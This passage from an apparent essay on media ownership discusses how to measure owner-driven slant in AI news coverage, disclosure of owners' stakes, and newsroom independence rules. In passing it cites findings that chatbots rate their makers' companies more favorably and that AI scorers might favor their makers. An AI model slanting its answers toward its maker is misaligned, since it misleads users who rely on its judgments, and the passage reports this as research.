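To use this measure on newspapers, a researcher would replace the models with outlets and the models' makers with the outlets' owners. The invented scores below run from 0 (hostile) to 1 (glowing) and cover only bad news.

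| | Stories about Amazon | Stories about other technology companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Comparison papers | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The comparison papers also cover Amazon somewhat more favorably, perhaps because its scandals were milder. Subtracting their difference (0.03) from the Post's (0.08) gives a partiality of 0.05, slightly above the figure for Anthropic's models.

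This calculation doesn't require a change of owner, so it suits the Post, which Bezos bought nine years before ChatGPT was released. But it has the same weakness as the Italian study, because the Post might criticize Amazon less because it is a big local employer rather than because Bezos owns the paper. If an outlet has changed owners, a researcher should apply difference-in-differences to its partiality.

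Newspapers also differ from chatbots because they can ignore a story, so the list of events must come from somewhere other than the outlets in the study. Finke and Casper found most of their stories through the Times and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. If a study of newsrooms did the same and used the Times for comparison, the Times would seem to miss almost nothing. Court filings, utility cases, regulators' decisions and company disclosures would make a fairer list.

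### A test on news outlets

CNN is the best place to start, because it changed owners on October 6, 2026, and had covered AI heavily before then. A researcher could collect its AI stories from the year before and the year after the sale, and do the same for CBS News, which changed owners in August 2025. The Washington Post's news and opinion sections would need separate analyses. For the South China Morning Post, a researcher would compare coverage of Qwen with coverage of Qwen's Chinese rivals.

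Each outlet would need 15 to 20 comparison outlets of the same type. Carragher provides ownership records for 9,761 news sites that could help find them, but the records lag behind recent sales. For American newspapers listed in both the records and an independent directory, the owners matched in 73.5 percent of cases, or 93.6 percent when a match with the previous owner was counted as correct. A researcher would have to check the owners by hand.

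Few of the comparison outlets would be neutral. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and owners of copyrighted material, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The researcher should record every deal and lawsuit by outlet, company and date, then repeat the analysis, leaving out a different comparison outlet each time. When Piper and Pearman dropped each of their 12 newspapers in turn, their 5-point gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points.

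Besides sales, the test could use the dates on which an owner acquired a new interest, such as when Amazon bought a stake in the reactor developer X-energy. If the Post's coverage of X-energy became more favorable afterward but its coverage of other reactor companies did not, a general change in the paper's politics would be an unlikely cause. Each case would involve few articles, but Amazon invests often enough that a researcher could combine many cases.

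Long comparisons over time need particular care because ChatGPT changed AI coverage by different amounts at different outlets. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), coverage roughly tripled at BuzzFeed after the launch and grew about tenfold at five Indian sites. Researchers should therefore compare the purchased outlet with outlets whose AI coverage followed a similar path before the sale.

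### What to score

The simplest test for omission is whether the outlet reported each event on the list within, say, a week. For events it did report, coders could record the story's length, placement, and tone, and whether it quoted anyone without a stake. They could also list ten important facts from the original documents and count how many appeared in the story. If a utility stated in a filing that a data center would raise household bills and the story left that out, the outlet would lose a point.

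A fact list can also reveal a slant that all the outlets share. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, Roth (2026) complains that American outlets usually present AI as a race between companies or countries and neglect its effects on the public. Roth is a critic of corporate media and gives examples rather than a count, but earlier research supports the idea of a shared slant. In 2018 the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported that nearly 60 percent of AI articles at six British outlets centered on industry products and announcements. Comparing each outlet's coverage with the documents might reveal such a slant, which comparing the outlets with each other would miss.

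A researcher could also track which events an outlet chooses to cover, looking for patterns across thousands of them. *A Dynamic Embedding Model of the Media Landscape* (2019) did this for American news outlets and found that their choices often became more alike after a purchase, as when Sinclair bought 14 television stations in 2017. Much of that similarity could come from outlets sharing copy, so a researcher studying CNN and CBS News would focus on whether they cover events that embarrass Oracle.

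The instructions for coders should define slant broadly enough to include coverage of policy. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which classifies types of bias, includes under "commercial bias" how outlets report wider debates that affect a company's profits. For example, a story about electricity prices can favor Amazon without naming it.

Coders should not know which outlet a story comes from, since someone who expects the Post to protect Amazon may read that slant into its stories. The researcher would remove the byline, the outlet's name and any disclosure, and replace company names with labels such as "Company A". Coders could still recognize some stories, so the researcher would ask them to guess the outlet after scoring each one. The guesses would show how well the blinding had worked, and the researcher could check whether the result held among stories whose outlet the coders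 guessed wrong.

AI models could do most of the scoring, but using them creates another conflict of interest when the stories concern their makers. Finke and Casper found no sign that models favored their makers when judging other models' answers, though this may not hold for news stories. The choice of model also affects the scores. In Piper and Pearman's study, GPT-4o's odds of finding a cautionary lesson in an article were about half those of Google's Gemini. A careful test would give every story to models from several companies and have people score a sample by hand.

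### How many stories, and how many owners

The number of stories needed depends on the size of the effect. A before-and-after comparison involves four groups: stories about the owner's company and about other companies, each before and after the sale. (The researcher would first subtract the comparison outlets' average score for the same events.) If each group has n stories, the required number is

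n = 4 × 7.84 × σ²/δ².

Here δ is the change in tone the researcher hopes to detect, and σ is how far a typical story's score falls from the average. I will set σ at 0.25.

The 4 accounts for the chance error in the four averages, and 7.84 is the standard value for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A similar formula works for percentages.

| Change to detect | Stories in each group | Total |
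|---|---|---|
| Tone rises by 0.15, about the partiality of xAI's models | 88 | 352 |
| Tone rises by 0.05, about the partiality of Anthropic's models | 784 | 3,136 |
| Share of stories that mention a law's drawbacks falls from 58 to 15 percent, as in the 1996 telecommunications study | 37 | 148 |
| Share of bad news that the outlet reports falls from 50 to 40 percent | 777 | 3,108 |

A study of a single outlet could detect a large effect. Piper and Pearman's sample contains 570 Post articles about AI from a little over 32 months, or about 210 a year. If a fifth of them concerned Amazon, the Post would take about two years to publish the 88 stories in the first row and almost 19 years to publish the 784 in the second. AI coverage has probably grown since 2024, which would shorten these times, but a slant as subtle as the one in Italian newspapers could still go undetected at a single outlet.

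Collecting more stories does not make up for having so few purchases. Suppose the gap in tone between coverage of one company and coverage of the rest typically drifts by 0.04 a year at any outlet, because reporters change jobs or an editor takes an interest in a subject. With one purchase, even a perfect count of every story could reliably detect only effects of about 0.11 (2.8 × 0.04) or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take five unrelated purchases.

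*Inference with few treated units* argues that common statistical methods can hide this uncertainty when a study has only one affected unit, such as one purchased outlet.

 

According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), the usual margins of error are far too small in a study with only one purchased outlet. The calculation fits that outlet's change exactly, which leaves no variation for estimating how much its coverage might have changed without the purchase.

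A safer method is to calculate the change at each comparison outlet too, as if it had been sold on the same day. With 19 comparison outlets, CNN's change would have to be the largest of the 20 for the probability of a chance result to be as low as 5 percent. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) describes a related test that can reach the stricter 2.5 percent level only with at least 14 comparison groups, and only if the affected group is not much more variable than the others.

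Even studies of ordinary newspapers have few ownership changes to analyze. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) found only 39, and the purchased papers did not move toward the political slant of the buyer's other outlets.

Since ChatGPT appeared, technology owners have bought CBS News, CNN and TBPN. TBPN has few close equivalents to compare it with. CBS News and CNN got new management and pressure to cut costs at the same time as a new owner, which makes the owner's effect harder to isolate. The Ellisons bought both networks, so a clear result at CNN would be evidence about them but a weak guide to how Bezos or Benioff behaves.

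Researchers have few sales of news outlets to study, but the Post's layoffs offer another way to measure slant, because some of the dismissed journalists will write about Amazon for other employers. A researcher could compare each reporter's stories about Amazon before and after the move, using the same reporter's stories about other companies to control for the new employer's style. Dozens of reporters would provide more evidence than one sale, though they would all have worked for the same owner.

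## Does disclosing the owner's stake protect readers?

Measuring a subtle slant could take years, but readers have to decide now how far to trust an editorial about data centers. If a newspaper discloses that its owner builds them, readers can allow for a possible bias without knowing whether there is one. In experiments, however, many people miss such disclosures, and those who notice them often don't allow enough for the possible bias.

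### How much a reader should discount

Suppose a reader thinks a proposed data center is as likely to help a town as to harm it. A newspaper whose owner has no stake supports 80 percent of helpful projects and 20 percent of harmful ones. If that paper supports this project, the reader should raise the chance that it is helpful from 50 percent to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 percent.

Now suppose the owner builds data centers, and the paper supports 95 percent of helpful projects and 60 percent of harmful ones. The same editorial should raise the reader's estimate to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61 percent. The table also includes a paper that supports every project. All the numbers are invented.

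| Owner's influence | Helpful projects the paper supports | Harmful projects the paper supports | Chance the project is helpful if the paper supports it | Chance if the paper opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Some | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

Disclosure should also make criticism of the owner's industry more convincing, as the last column shows. Readers had reason to give extra weight to the Post's front-page story about residents fighting an Amazon data center, because Jeff Bezos owns the paper.

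But Bezos owns the Post in all three rows, so disclosing his ownership doesn't tell readers how much to discount the editorial. If he had no influence, discounting it would be a mistake. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain argues that disclosure works only if people can estimate the bias and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no harm.

### What outlets promise

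Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), American journalists should avoid conflicts of interest and disclose the ones they can't avoid. The code is voluntary. It calls for prominent labels on sponsored content, but it has no rule about where or how often an outlet should disclose a conflict.

The Washington Post, in a version of its policies archived in 2020, promised to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Its detailed rules mostly covered journalists' own conflicts, such as gifts, free trips and relatives' jobs. A separate entry named Bezos as the owner, but the conflict-of-interest section had no rule on when to mention him in an article. The same page included a 1935 principle that the paper's duty is to the public, "not to the private interests of its owners".

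The Post's policy also allowed an editor's note when a correction raised "a significant ethical matter". By that standard, the paper's unannounced change to its ballroom editorial in 2025 deserved a note.

It is unclear what Time and TBPN require in writing, though both have made some disclosures.

A standing page, like the Post's page about its ownership, can list every company the owner has invested in. European law also requires outlets to make their owners' names easy to find. But readers must look for a standing page and guess which of the owner's investments matters to the article they are reading. If the article itself discloses the relevant investment, they don't have to do either.

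### Hard cases

The Post would disclose more conflicts of interest than it does now if it had to disclose its owner's stake whenever the owner would gain or lose noticeably from readers taking an article's advice, but some decisions would still be difficult.

Editors can't disclose a private investment they don't know about, so Bezos would have to tell them what his private fund owns. They would then have to judge whether each investment is relevant. The Post's 2025 editorial on small military reactors should have mentioned Amazon's stake in the reactor developer X-energy. The fund's stake in a nuclear fusion venture mattered less, because fusion is a different technology and might compete with small reactors for public money.

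A second problem is deciding which indirect business ties to disclose. OpenAI is one of Amazon's big cloud customers, so Bezos could lose money from a law that hurt only OpenAI. But OpenAI has its own suppliers, which have suppliers too, and an editor could not trace every connection. One reasonable cutoff is to disclose a partner only if losing its business would be serious enough for the owner's company to warn its shareholders. OpenAI's contract with Amazon would surely qualify, while a small company that rents a few Amazon servers would not.

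Guest columnists don't work for the owner, and the retired Air Force officer who praised data centers in the Post may never have thought about Amazon's profits. But the paper's editors chose his column, so they still had a conflict of interest. Their note about his credentials could easily have included a sentence about Bezos.

A podcast needs a spoken disclosure, since people listening in the car won't read the episode notes. Trusting News, a project that helps newsrooms explain their work, praises an example from the American public broadcaster NPR, in which host Steve Inskeep told listeners that Amazon was a financial supporter and added that "we are raising these questions about Amazon all the same". The disclosure took a few seconds, and the Post could have made a similar one in its 50-minute podcast defending data centers, ideally near the beginning and again after a break.

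A licensing deal creates a conflict of interest for an outlet regardless of its owner's business. The Washington Post should disclose its deal with OpenAI in articles about the company, and also in articles about copyright or AI search, because both affect the contract's value. It could do so even if the price is confidential.

These rules, if applied strictly, would require a disclosure on much of what the Post publishes. Columbia Journalism Review argued during the Biden administration that nearly every policy issue the paper covers affects Bezos's interests. Readers who see the same sentence under every article will probably stop reading it.

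### Whether readers notice

Few readers look at an outlet's standing pages for long, even when they know they will have to judge the outlet. Wojdynski and Varnum (2023), in *The Search for Credibility*, tracked the eyes of 79 adults who read investigative articles on six news sites, including the Post's. While reading, the participants looked for an average of four seconds at links to information such as the outlet's funding and standards. They then had three minutes to explore the site before rating its credibility, and spent about 26 seconds on policy pages and 72 seconds on articles. People reading at home, who don't have to rate the site, would probably spend less time on policy pages.

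Readers may also miss a label on the article itself. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) reports a 2017 experiment in which 800 American adults were shown an article about mobile banking. For most of them, the page carried a label indicating that Bank of America had paid for it. Some labels used small gray type and vague wording such as "partner content", while others used large type on a red background and called the article a paid advertisement. Fewer than one in ten participants recognized it as advertising. Better labels increased recognition, but people who recognized the advertising thought less of the publisher, so clearer disclosures may hurt an outlet's reputation.

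Paid articles imitate news, so people may be quicker to notice an owner's name in an ordinary editorial. But the experiment also casts doubt on the idea that readers already know who owns an outlet. Afterward, participants chose the article's publisher from a list of five. Only 38 percent of those who had seen it on a New York Times page chose the Times, and 42 percent of those who had seen it in The Wall Street Journal chose the Journal. Readers who don't remember that an article came from the Post can't take Bezos's stake in Amazon into account, even if they know he owns the paper.

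In a field test at three McClatchy newspapers, University of Texas researchers added explanations of how and why journalists had reported a story. Nieman Lab reported that the explanations did little to increase trust, partly because readers had to notice them first.

### Whether readers adjust

People trust an author less when they learn of a conflict of interest. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans. Respondents rated how much they believed a research finding, then read about an author's conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and reported how it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28 percent on average.

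That figure understates how much a conflict reduces the value of a finding, because respondents had presumably allowed for some conflicts before they read about one. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in an earlier draft of the same paper, corrected for this with the formula

D = r / (1 − λ(1 − r)).

Here r is the fall in trust, λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, and D is how much less a conflicted paper is worth than an otherwise identical one without a conflict. In one leading economics journal, 39 percent of papers had a potential conflict. With that share as λ and r = 0.28, D is 0.28/(1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or about 39 percent, which matches the average discount in the 2025 version.

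Readers who already assume that every newspaper serves its owner will hardly react to a disclosure of the owner's stake, because they have already discounted the article. They also distrust papers whose owners have no stake in the story, and those papers could benefit from telling readers that.

The size of a payment made little difference. Trust fell 37 percent when an author had received $10,000 and 44 percent when the sum was $1 million. Control over the paper mattered more. When a company had supplied the data for a study, trust rose 12 percent if it had given up its right to review the paper and fell 52 percent if it had kept that right. If newspaper readers think the same way, they would learn more from a statement about whether the owner can influence an article than from one about the value of the owner's shares.

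These results may exaggerate the effect of a disclosure on ordinary readers. In the survey, the researchers pointed out the conflict to respondents and then asked whether it had changed their minds, which hinted that it should. In January 2026 they added an experiment to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), a public list of planned economics experiments. Some of the 20,878 participants will see the finding alone and others will see it with a conflict, so nobody will have to revise an earlier answer.

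Readers who distrust an author may also fail to correct for the author's bias. In an experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up or down, and others learned that it was random. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference, even though accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100. Someone who reads in an editorial that a data center will create 1,000 jobs may likewise start from that number, even after learning that the outlet's owner builds data centers.

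### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure might also change what the adviser says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they hear, and that they may feel less guilty about giving biased advice once they have warned the other person, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The experimenters tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid others more when the estimator guessed too high. Two groups had this conflict of interest, and estimators learned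 about it in only one of them.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions by another $4 when the conflict was disclosed. The gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by about $2.50, which was not enough to offset the added inflation. Estimators made larger errors and seemed to earn less, though the differences in pay narrowly missed statistical significance.

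The jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed people closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation reports a 261-person follow-up that avoided this problem. The task was to estimate the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested an average of $236,137, and those who had to handwrite a disclosure suggested $255,394.

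In 2019 Sah repeated the house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest, but there was little or no sign that disclosure made the recipients' estimates worse.

Other experiments have had different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when the audience could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Cain was defending his own work,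 but the objection is good, particularly for newspapers, because an editorial writer who supports data centers probably isn't lying, and nobody can prove otherwise.

Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, but they gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse, and that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Newspapers compete for readers, but readers rarely learn whether an editorial about a data center was right.

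A Post editorial writer doesn't earn more when readers overestimate the benefits of a data center, so the writer has little reason to exaggerate to make up for a disclosure. Moral licensing is easier to imagine, since a writer who has disclosed Bezos's stake may feel free to leave out the best opposing argument. No published experiment seems to have tested this on journalists. Researchers could ask opinion writers to draft an editorial about a fictional owner's industry and tell half of them beforehand that a disclosure would appear with it.

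Disclosure may work better for conflicts that people can avoid. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which disclosure could help when advisers could turn down the conflict. The Post's editors can't get rid of Bezos's Amazon shares, but TBPN's hosts could stop advising OpenAI on marketing. They might be more inclined to if they had to mention that work whenever they discussed OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

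### Marcus's defense, and the story nobody assigned

Ruth Marcus, the former deputy editorial page editor of the Post, told Folkenflik that she and her colleagues believed "disclosure resolved a lot of concerns". She considers it especially important when the conflict involves the owner. The experiments don't refute her view, because disclosure can be useful even if most readers ignore it. An editor who has to write a disclosure must first ask whether the owner has a stake. Outsiders can also check whether the disclosure is there. Bill Grueskin got the ballroom editorial changed by pointing out that it lacked one, whereas a complaint about bias might have led to an endless argument.

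But Marcus was describing a page whose editors could generally disagree with Bezos. A note that Bezos owns the paper leaves out the more important fact that he now decides what the page stands for.

Disclosures appear in published articles, so they can't tell readers about stories that nobody assigned. Even if the Post disclosed its owner's stake in every relevant article, readers would not learn from those disclosures that it had dismissed its Amazon reporter. The paper could publish a yearly count of its stories about Amazon, Google and Microsoft and of the reporters it assigned to each, though this would not show whether the stories were any good.

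### A standard for AI coverage

The owner would first have to give editors a list of significant investments, including private ones, and update it when they change. Editors would add the outlet's own deals with AI companies and its lawsuits against them. The outlet could then post a public version on a standing page. This is realistic at the Post or Time, but harder at the many American news sites whose owners are difficult to identify.

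An article would need a disclosure whenever the policy or company it discusses could noticeably affect an interest on the list, whether or not the article names the owner's company. The rule would cover editorials, guest columns, news stories and podcasts. If an outlet added a disclosure late, it would tell readers that it had done so.

A disclosure should be specific. Readers of an article about self-driving cars learn little from "Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post." It would be more useful to write that Amazon, which Bezos founded, plans to run a self-driving taxi service in Washington and needs the city's permission. Trusting News also advises newsrooms to explain whether their owners control what they publish. On the Post's opinion pages, that would mean adding that Bezos sets the section's priorities. A specific disclosure is also harder to ignore because it changes from one article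 to the next.

The disclosure should still be short. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested statements about the use of AI in news writing, not ownership, but the problem of length is the same. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed statements, although only the detailed ones reduced trust. Most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option of more detail. One sentence near the top of an article, with a link to the full list, would suit both groups. A fall in trust would not necessarily be a failure, because readers should trust a slanted article less.

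Outlets could test a disclosure's wording before adopting it by showing different versions to randomly chosen readers, then asking them who owns the outlet and what the owner stands to gain. If 10 percent of readers answered correctly with the old wording and 20 percent with the new one, about 200 readers per version would usually be enough to detect the improvement. A large newspaper could recruit that many in a day.

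## Rules that limit an owner's power over the newsroom

Even when an outlet discloses its owner's stake, the owner can still dismiss an editor or block an editorial. Some outlets have rules that restrict what the owner may do. The table lists five kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | Who can invoke it | What it can stop | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Nobody | Nothing, once the owner changes his mind | Critics, by embarrassing the owner |
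| Ombudsman | Anyone with a complaint | Nothing directly, but an ombudsman can expose a problem | The ombudsman's employer |
| Committee with a say over editors | The committee and the editors | The owner replacing an editor or taking away the editor's authority | The committee, under a contract with the owner |
| Journalists' vote | Newsroom staff | The appointment of an editor they reject | The outlet's statutes or a contract |
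| Trust or foundation | Its board | A sale to an unsuitable buyer, and any private owner's control | The board, under the trust's or foundation's own rules |

### Promises from the owner

Eugene Meyer, the financier who bought The Washington Post in 1933, promised to run an independent newspaper and largely did. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Real Story of the Washington Post's Editorial Independence* (2025) says that Meyer wanted the United States to mobilize against Hitler but put up with editorials favoring neutrality because his editor, Felix Morley, believed in neutrality. The Post changed its position only when Morley left in August 1940. Meyer's son-in-law, Philip Graham, broke with Meyer's practice in 1952 by endorsing Dwight Eisenhower for president, and he kept the cartoonist Herblock out of the paper for several weeks before the election.

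Jeff Bezos also showed restraint at first, saying that the most important things about an old institution "cannot be imposed from the outside" and that an owner who tried to change them would be squandering a resource. Eleven years after buying the Post, he blocked its endorsement of Kamala Harris, and nobody could hold him to his earlier statement.

A few months later, the Post rejected a cartoon by Ann Telnaes that showed Bezos and three other business leaders kneeling with bags of cash. Telnaes resigned, saying that nobody had killed a cartoon of hers because of its target before. Nobody has shown that Bezos asked the paper to reject it. If editors were guessing at what he wanted, a promise not to interfere would not have helped her, even if he had kept it.

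A public promise may still deter an owner a little, since breaking it makes any favoritism look worse. OpenAI also put its promise to TBPN in a contract, which the hosts could in principle enforce. But the hosts work for OpenAI's marketing effort, so they have little reason to try.

### The ombudsman at CBS News

An ombudsman works inside a news outlet, investigates complaints about its coverage and usually reports the findings to the public. Many American newsrooms, including the Post and The New York Times, have abolished the job. CBS News gained an ombudsman in 2025, the "bias monitor" that the Ellisons had promised the FCC, who was to review complaints of bias for two years. The FCC had to approve the sale because it transferred the licenses of 22 local television stations, according to Michigan Public.

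Paramount chose Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, as ombudsman for CBS News. Bauder (2025) noted in *CBS News’ new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* that Weinstein had little background in journalism and no public role. He reported to Paramount's president, Jeff Shell. Straight Arrow News' *CBS hires conservative ombudsman as part of merger pledge to report bias* describes the job as a "transparency vehicle, not an oversight vehicle".

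The watchdog role at CBS News has provided little transparency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What’s he doing?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, found that Weinstein, the watchdog, had made no public statement about CBS's coverage in his first nine months. Two people said he had told employees he was scheduled to work one day a month. He passes possible problems to Paramount's executives, who decide whether to raise them with CBS News.

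In December 2025, Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, sent Weinstein a formal complaint alleging that President Trump had improperly influenced the editing of his own *60 Minutes* interview (Raskin, 2025). Paramount's general counsel replied instead of Weinstein and said that CBS had cut the interview for length. In June 2026, Bari Weiss fired three *60 Minutes* correspondents who had accused her of injecting political bias into their stories. CBS denies the accusation. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, told CNN that he didn't think Weinstein should look into the correspondents' complaints.

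Paramount says that Weinstein has independently assessed the issues people brought to him and discussed them with its leaders when appropriate. He may have done some good in private, but outsiders can't check. The arrangement would be particularly useless for a complaint about coverage of Oracle. If CBS dropped an investigation of Oracle's data centers, for example, the complaint would go to executives who work for the Ellisons.

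Disclosure doesn't explain why a story never ran, but an ombudsman who publishes can ask. After the Post's editors dismissed the reporter who covered Amazon, an ombudsman could have asked them who would investigate the company, and printed the answer. National Public Radio's public editor, Kelly McBride, is also a senior vice president at the journalism institute Poynter, so she doesn't depend entirely on NPR for her career. But a public ombudsman can't overrule anyone, and the owner can abolish the job.

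### The Wall Street Journal's committee

When the Bancroft family sold The Wall Street Journal to Rupert Murdoch in 2007, it insisted on a committee to protect the paper's editors. Under the agreement that News Corp signed, the committee has five members who are independent of the company and of both families. It must approve the appointment or removal of the managing editor and the editorial page editor, as well as changes that would push an editor out, such as a large pay cut. The managing editor decides what news to cover, and the editorial page editor has the final say over the page's positions.

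Editors can appeal to the committee, which makes binding decisions and can publish its findings in the Journal. It chooses its own new members, though News Corp can object on reasonable grounds. These powers make the committee far harder for the owner to ignore than Weinstein is.

If Bezos had signed an agreement like the Journal's in 2013, the Post's opinion editor could have published the Harris endorsement against his wishes. Bezos would also have needed the editor's consent to narrow the opinion section in 2025, and the committee's consent to replace the editor. But the editor, David Shipley, resigned, and the Journal's agreement at first had no procedure for resignations.

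Murdoch found that gap within months, when Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned in April 2008. The committee learned of the resignation afterward, when Murdoch phoned its members. It protested that this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement" but decided that it had no practical way to "unresign" him, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008). Dean Starkman, who wrote the article, thought the committee had been slow as well as unlucky, because everyone in the business knew that Brauchli was under pressure. The committee then approved Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had already made publisher, as managing editor, and Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ‘s Committee of the Absurd* (2008) mocked it that May.

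News Corp later agreed to amendments. It has to tell the committee about possible changes in good time and get approval before doing anything that might lead to an editor's removal, Talking Biz News reported. The amendments also protect whoever does the editors' jobs, whatever their titles. This would make it harder to repeat the Brauchli affair, though an editor who accepts a generous payment to leave is still unlikely to complain.

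In 2011, during the phone-hacking scandal at News Corp's British newspapers, the committee said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal (Insurance Journal, *Panel Says No Evidence of Wrongdoing at Dow Jones*, 2011). In March 2026, appointing the two top editors still required its approval, according to Business Wire. But Kedia and Kim found that the Journal's tone toward News Corp's competitors grew harsher after the sale, so the committee evidently did not prevent that change. A veto over appointments is poorly suited to preventing small shifts in wording or restraining an editor who shares the owner's views.

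News Corp had set up a similar arrangement earlier, when it bought The Times of London. International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reports that a former editor, Harold Evans, said the arrangement had failed to keep Murdoch from influencing the paper.

News Corp also kept the final decision on budgets. An owner bound by the same terms could still have cut a third of the Post's staff, but the editor would have chosen which jobs to cut. This matters for AI coverage because an editor who could not be fired for that choice might have kept the reporter who covered Amazon and made cuts elsewhere.

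### The right to quit, refuse or vote

French law gives journalists individual rights against owners. A journalist can leave with favorable severance when a new owner buys the paper, or when its editorial line changes enough to harm the journalist's honor, reputation or moral interests. Journalists can also refuse to sign work that someone has altered against their will.

Journalists rarely use these rights. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à protéger la liberté éditoriale* (Taillé-Polian, 2024) cites a union leader's estimate that only two or three journalists a year leave because of a changed editorial line. Those who take the severance money leave the owner in control of the newsroom. A parliamentary review found no case of a journalist using the right to refuse. Several witnesses told the reviewers that editors had altered articles without consulting the writers, to avoid offending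 a shareholder or a regular advertiser. The writers presumably stayed quiet because they feared for their jobs.

Some French newsrooms vote on their editors. At Le Monde, the journalists' society, which includes 97 percent of the paper's journalists, votes every six years on the director the shareholders propose. The candidate needs at least 60 percent of the votes cast. The power dates from 1951, when the staff resisted a takeover attempt by right-wing shareholders, according to openDemocracy's *Le Monde’s democratic coup*.

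Journalists at the business newspaper Les Échos have a weaker version of Le Monde's rule, which they won in 2007 when the luxury goods company LVMH bought the paper. They can reject the owner's candidate only with a majority of all eligible voters, so abstaining has the same effect as voting for the candidate. Suppose 245 people can vote, and 90 vote for the candidate, 110 vote against and 45 abstain. The candidate would lose at Le Monde, with 45 percent of the votes cast, but win at Les Échos, where rejection takes 123 votes.

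In March 2023 LVMH forced out the editor of Les Échos, Nicolas Barré. The company then drew up a list of 320 people to vote on his replacement, including some who weren't journalists. After a strike, the journalists got the list cut to 245. That September, 66.9 percent of those on the list, or about 164 people, rejected LVMH's candidate. The same 164 votes would have been only 51 percent of the original list, so whoever draws up the list can nearly decide the result. Six months after the vote, the paper still had no editor.

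The staff of the Journal du dimanche, a Sunday newspaper, had no vote on who became editor. When its owners appointed a hard-right editor, Geoffroy Lejeune, in 2023, the staff went on strike for 40 days but failed to stop the appointment. Columbia Journalism Review's *A newspaper hired a hard-right editor. Its staff walked out* reports that ministers expressed concern but didn't think it was their place to block a lawful appointment by a private company. By early October, more than 90 percent of the newsroom had left or was leaving, according to European Journalism Observatory's *The far-right drift causing growing concerns over press freedom in France*. The Observatory lists the paper among Vincent Bolloré's holdings, and his channel CNews had similar staff turnover.

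The best evidence that a vote matters is that, in the same year, the owner's choice of editor took over at the Journal du dimanche but not at Les Échos. These are only two cases, though, and LVMH may have cared less about the politics of Les Échos than the owners of the Journal du dimanche did about their paper's.

Some outlets let the owner or board override staff votes on appointments after repeated rejections. At Libération, the owner can appoint anyone once the staff have rejected three candidates, and at Mediapart, an investigative news site, the board can decide after two rejections. A patient owner could therefore overcome staff opposition, but only after a good deal of bad publicity.

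Sophie Taillé-Polian, a Green member of parliament, proposed in 2024 to extend these votes to all state-aided newspapers that cover politics and general news. A newspaper without a vote would have lost its aid, and broadcasters would have needed one to get a frequency. A parliamentary committee rejected the bill. In June 2026, French newsrooms' votes still rested on statutes and charters, not on any binding law, according to *Pour un droit d'agrément à France Télévisions* (2026), a motion by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT.

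Electing the editor by staff vote makes a newsroom independent of the owner, but it could also introduce a different slant. Journalists have their own disputes with AI companies over copyright and jobs, and might prefer an editor who shares their views. At Le Monde, journalists also receive a quarter of the revenue the paper earns from AI companies, which gives them a reason to favor those companies.

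### Trusts and foundations

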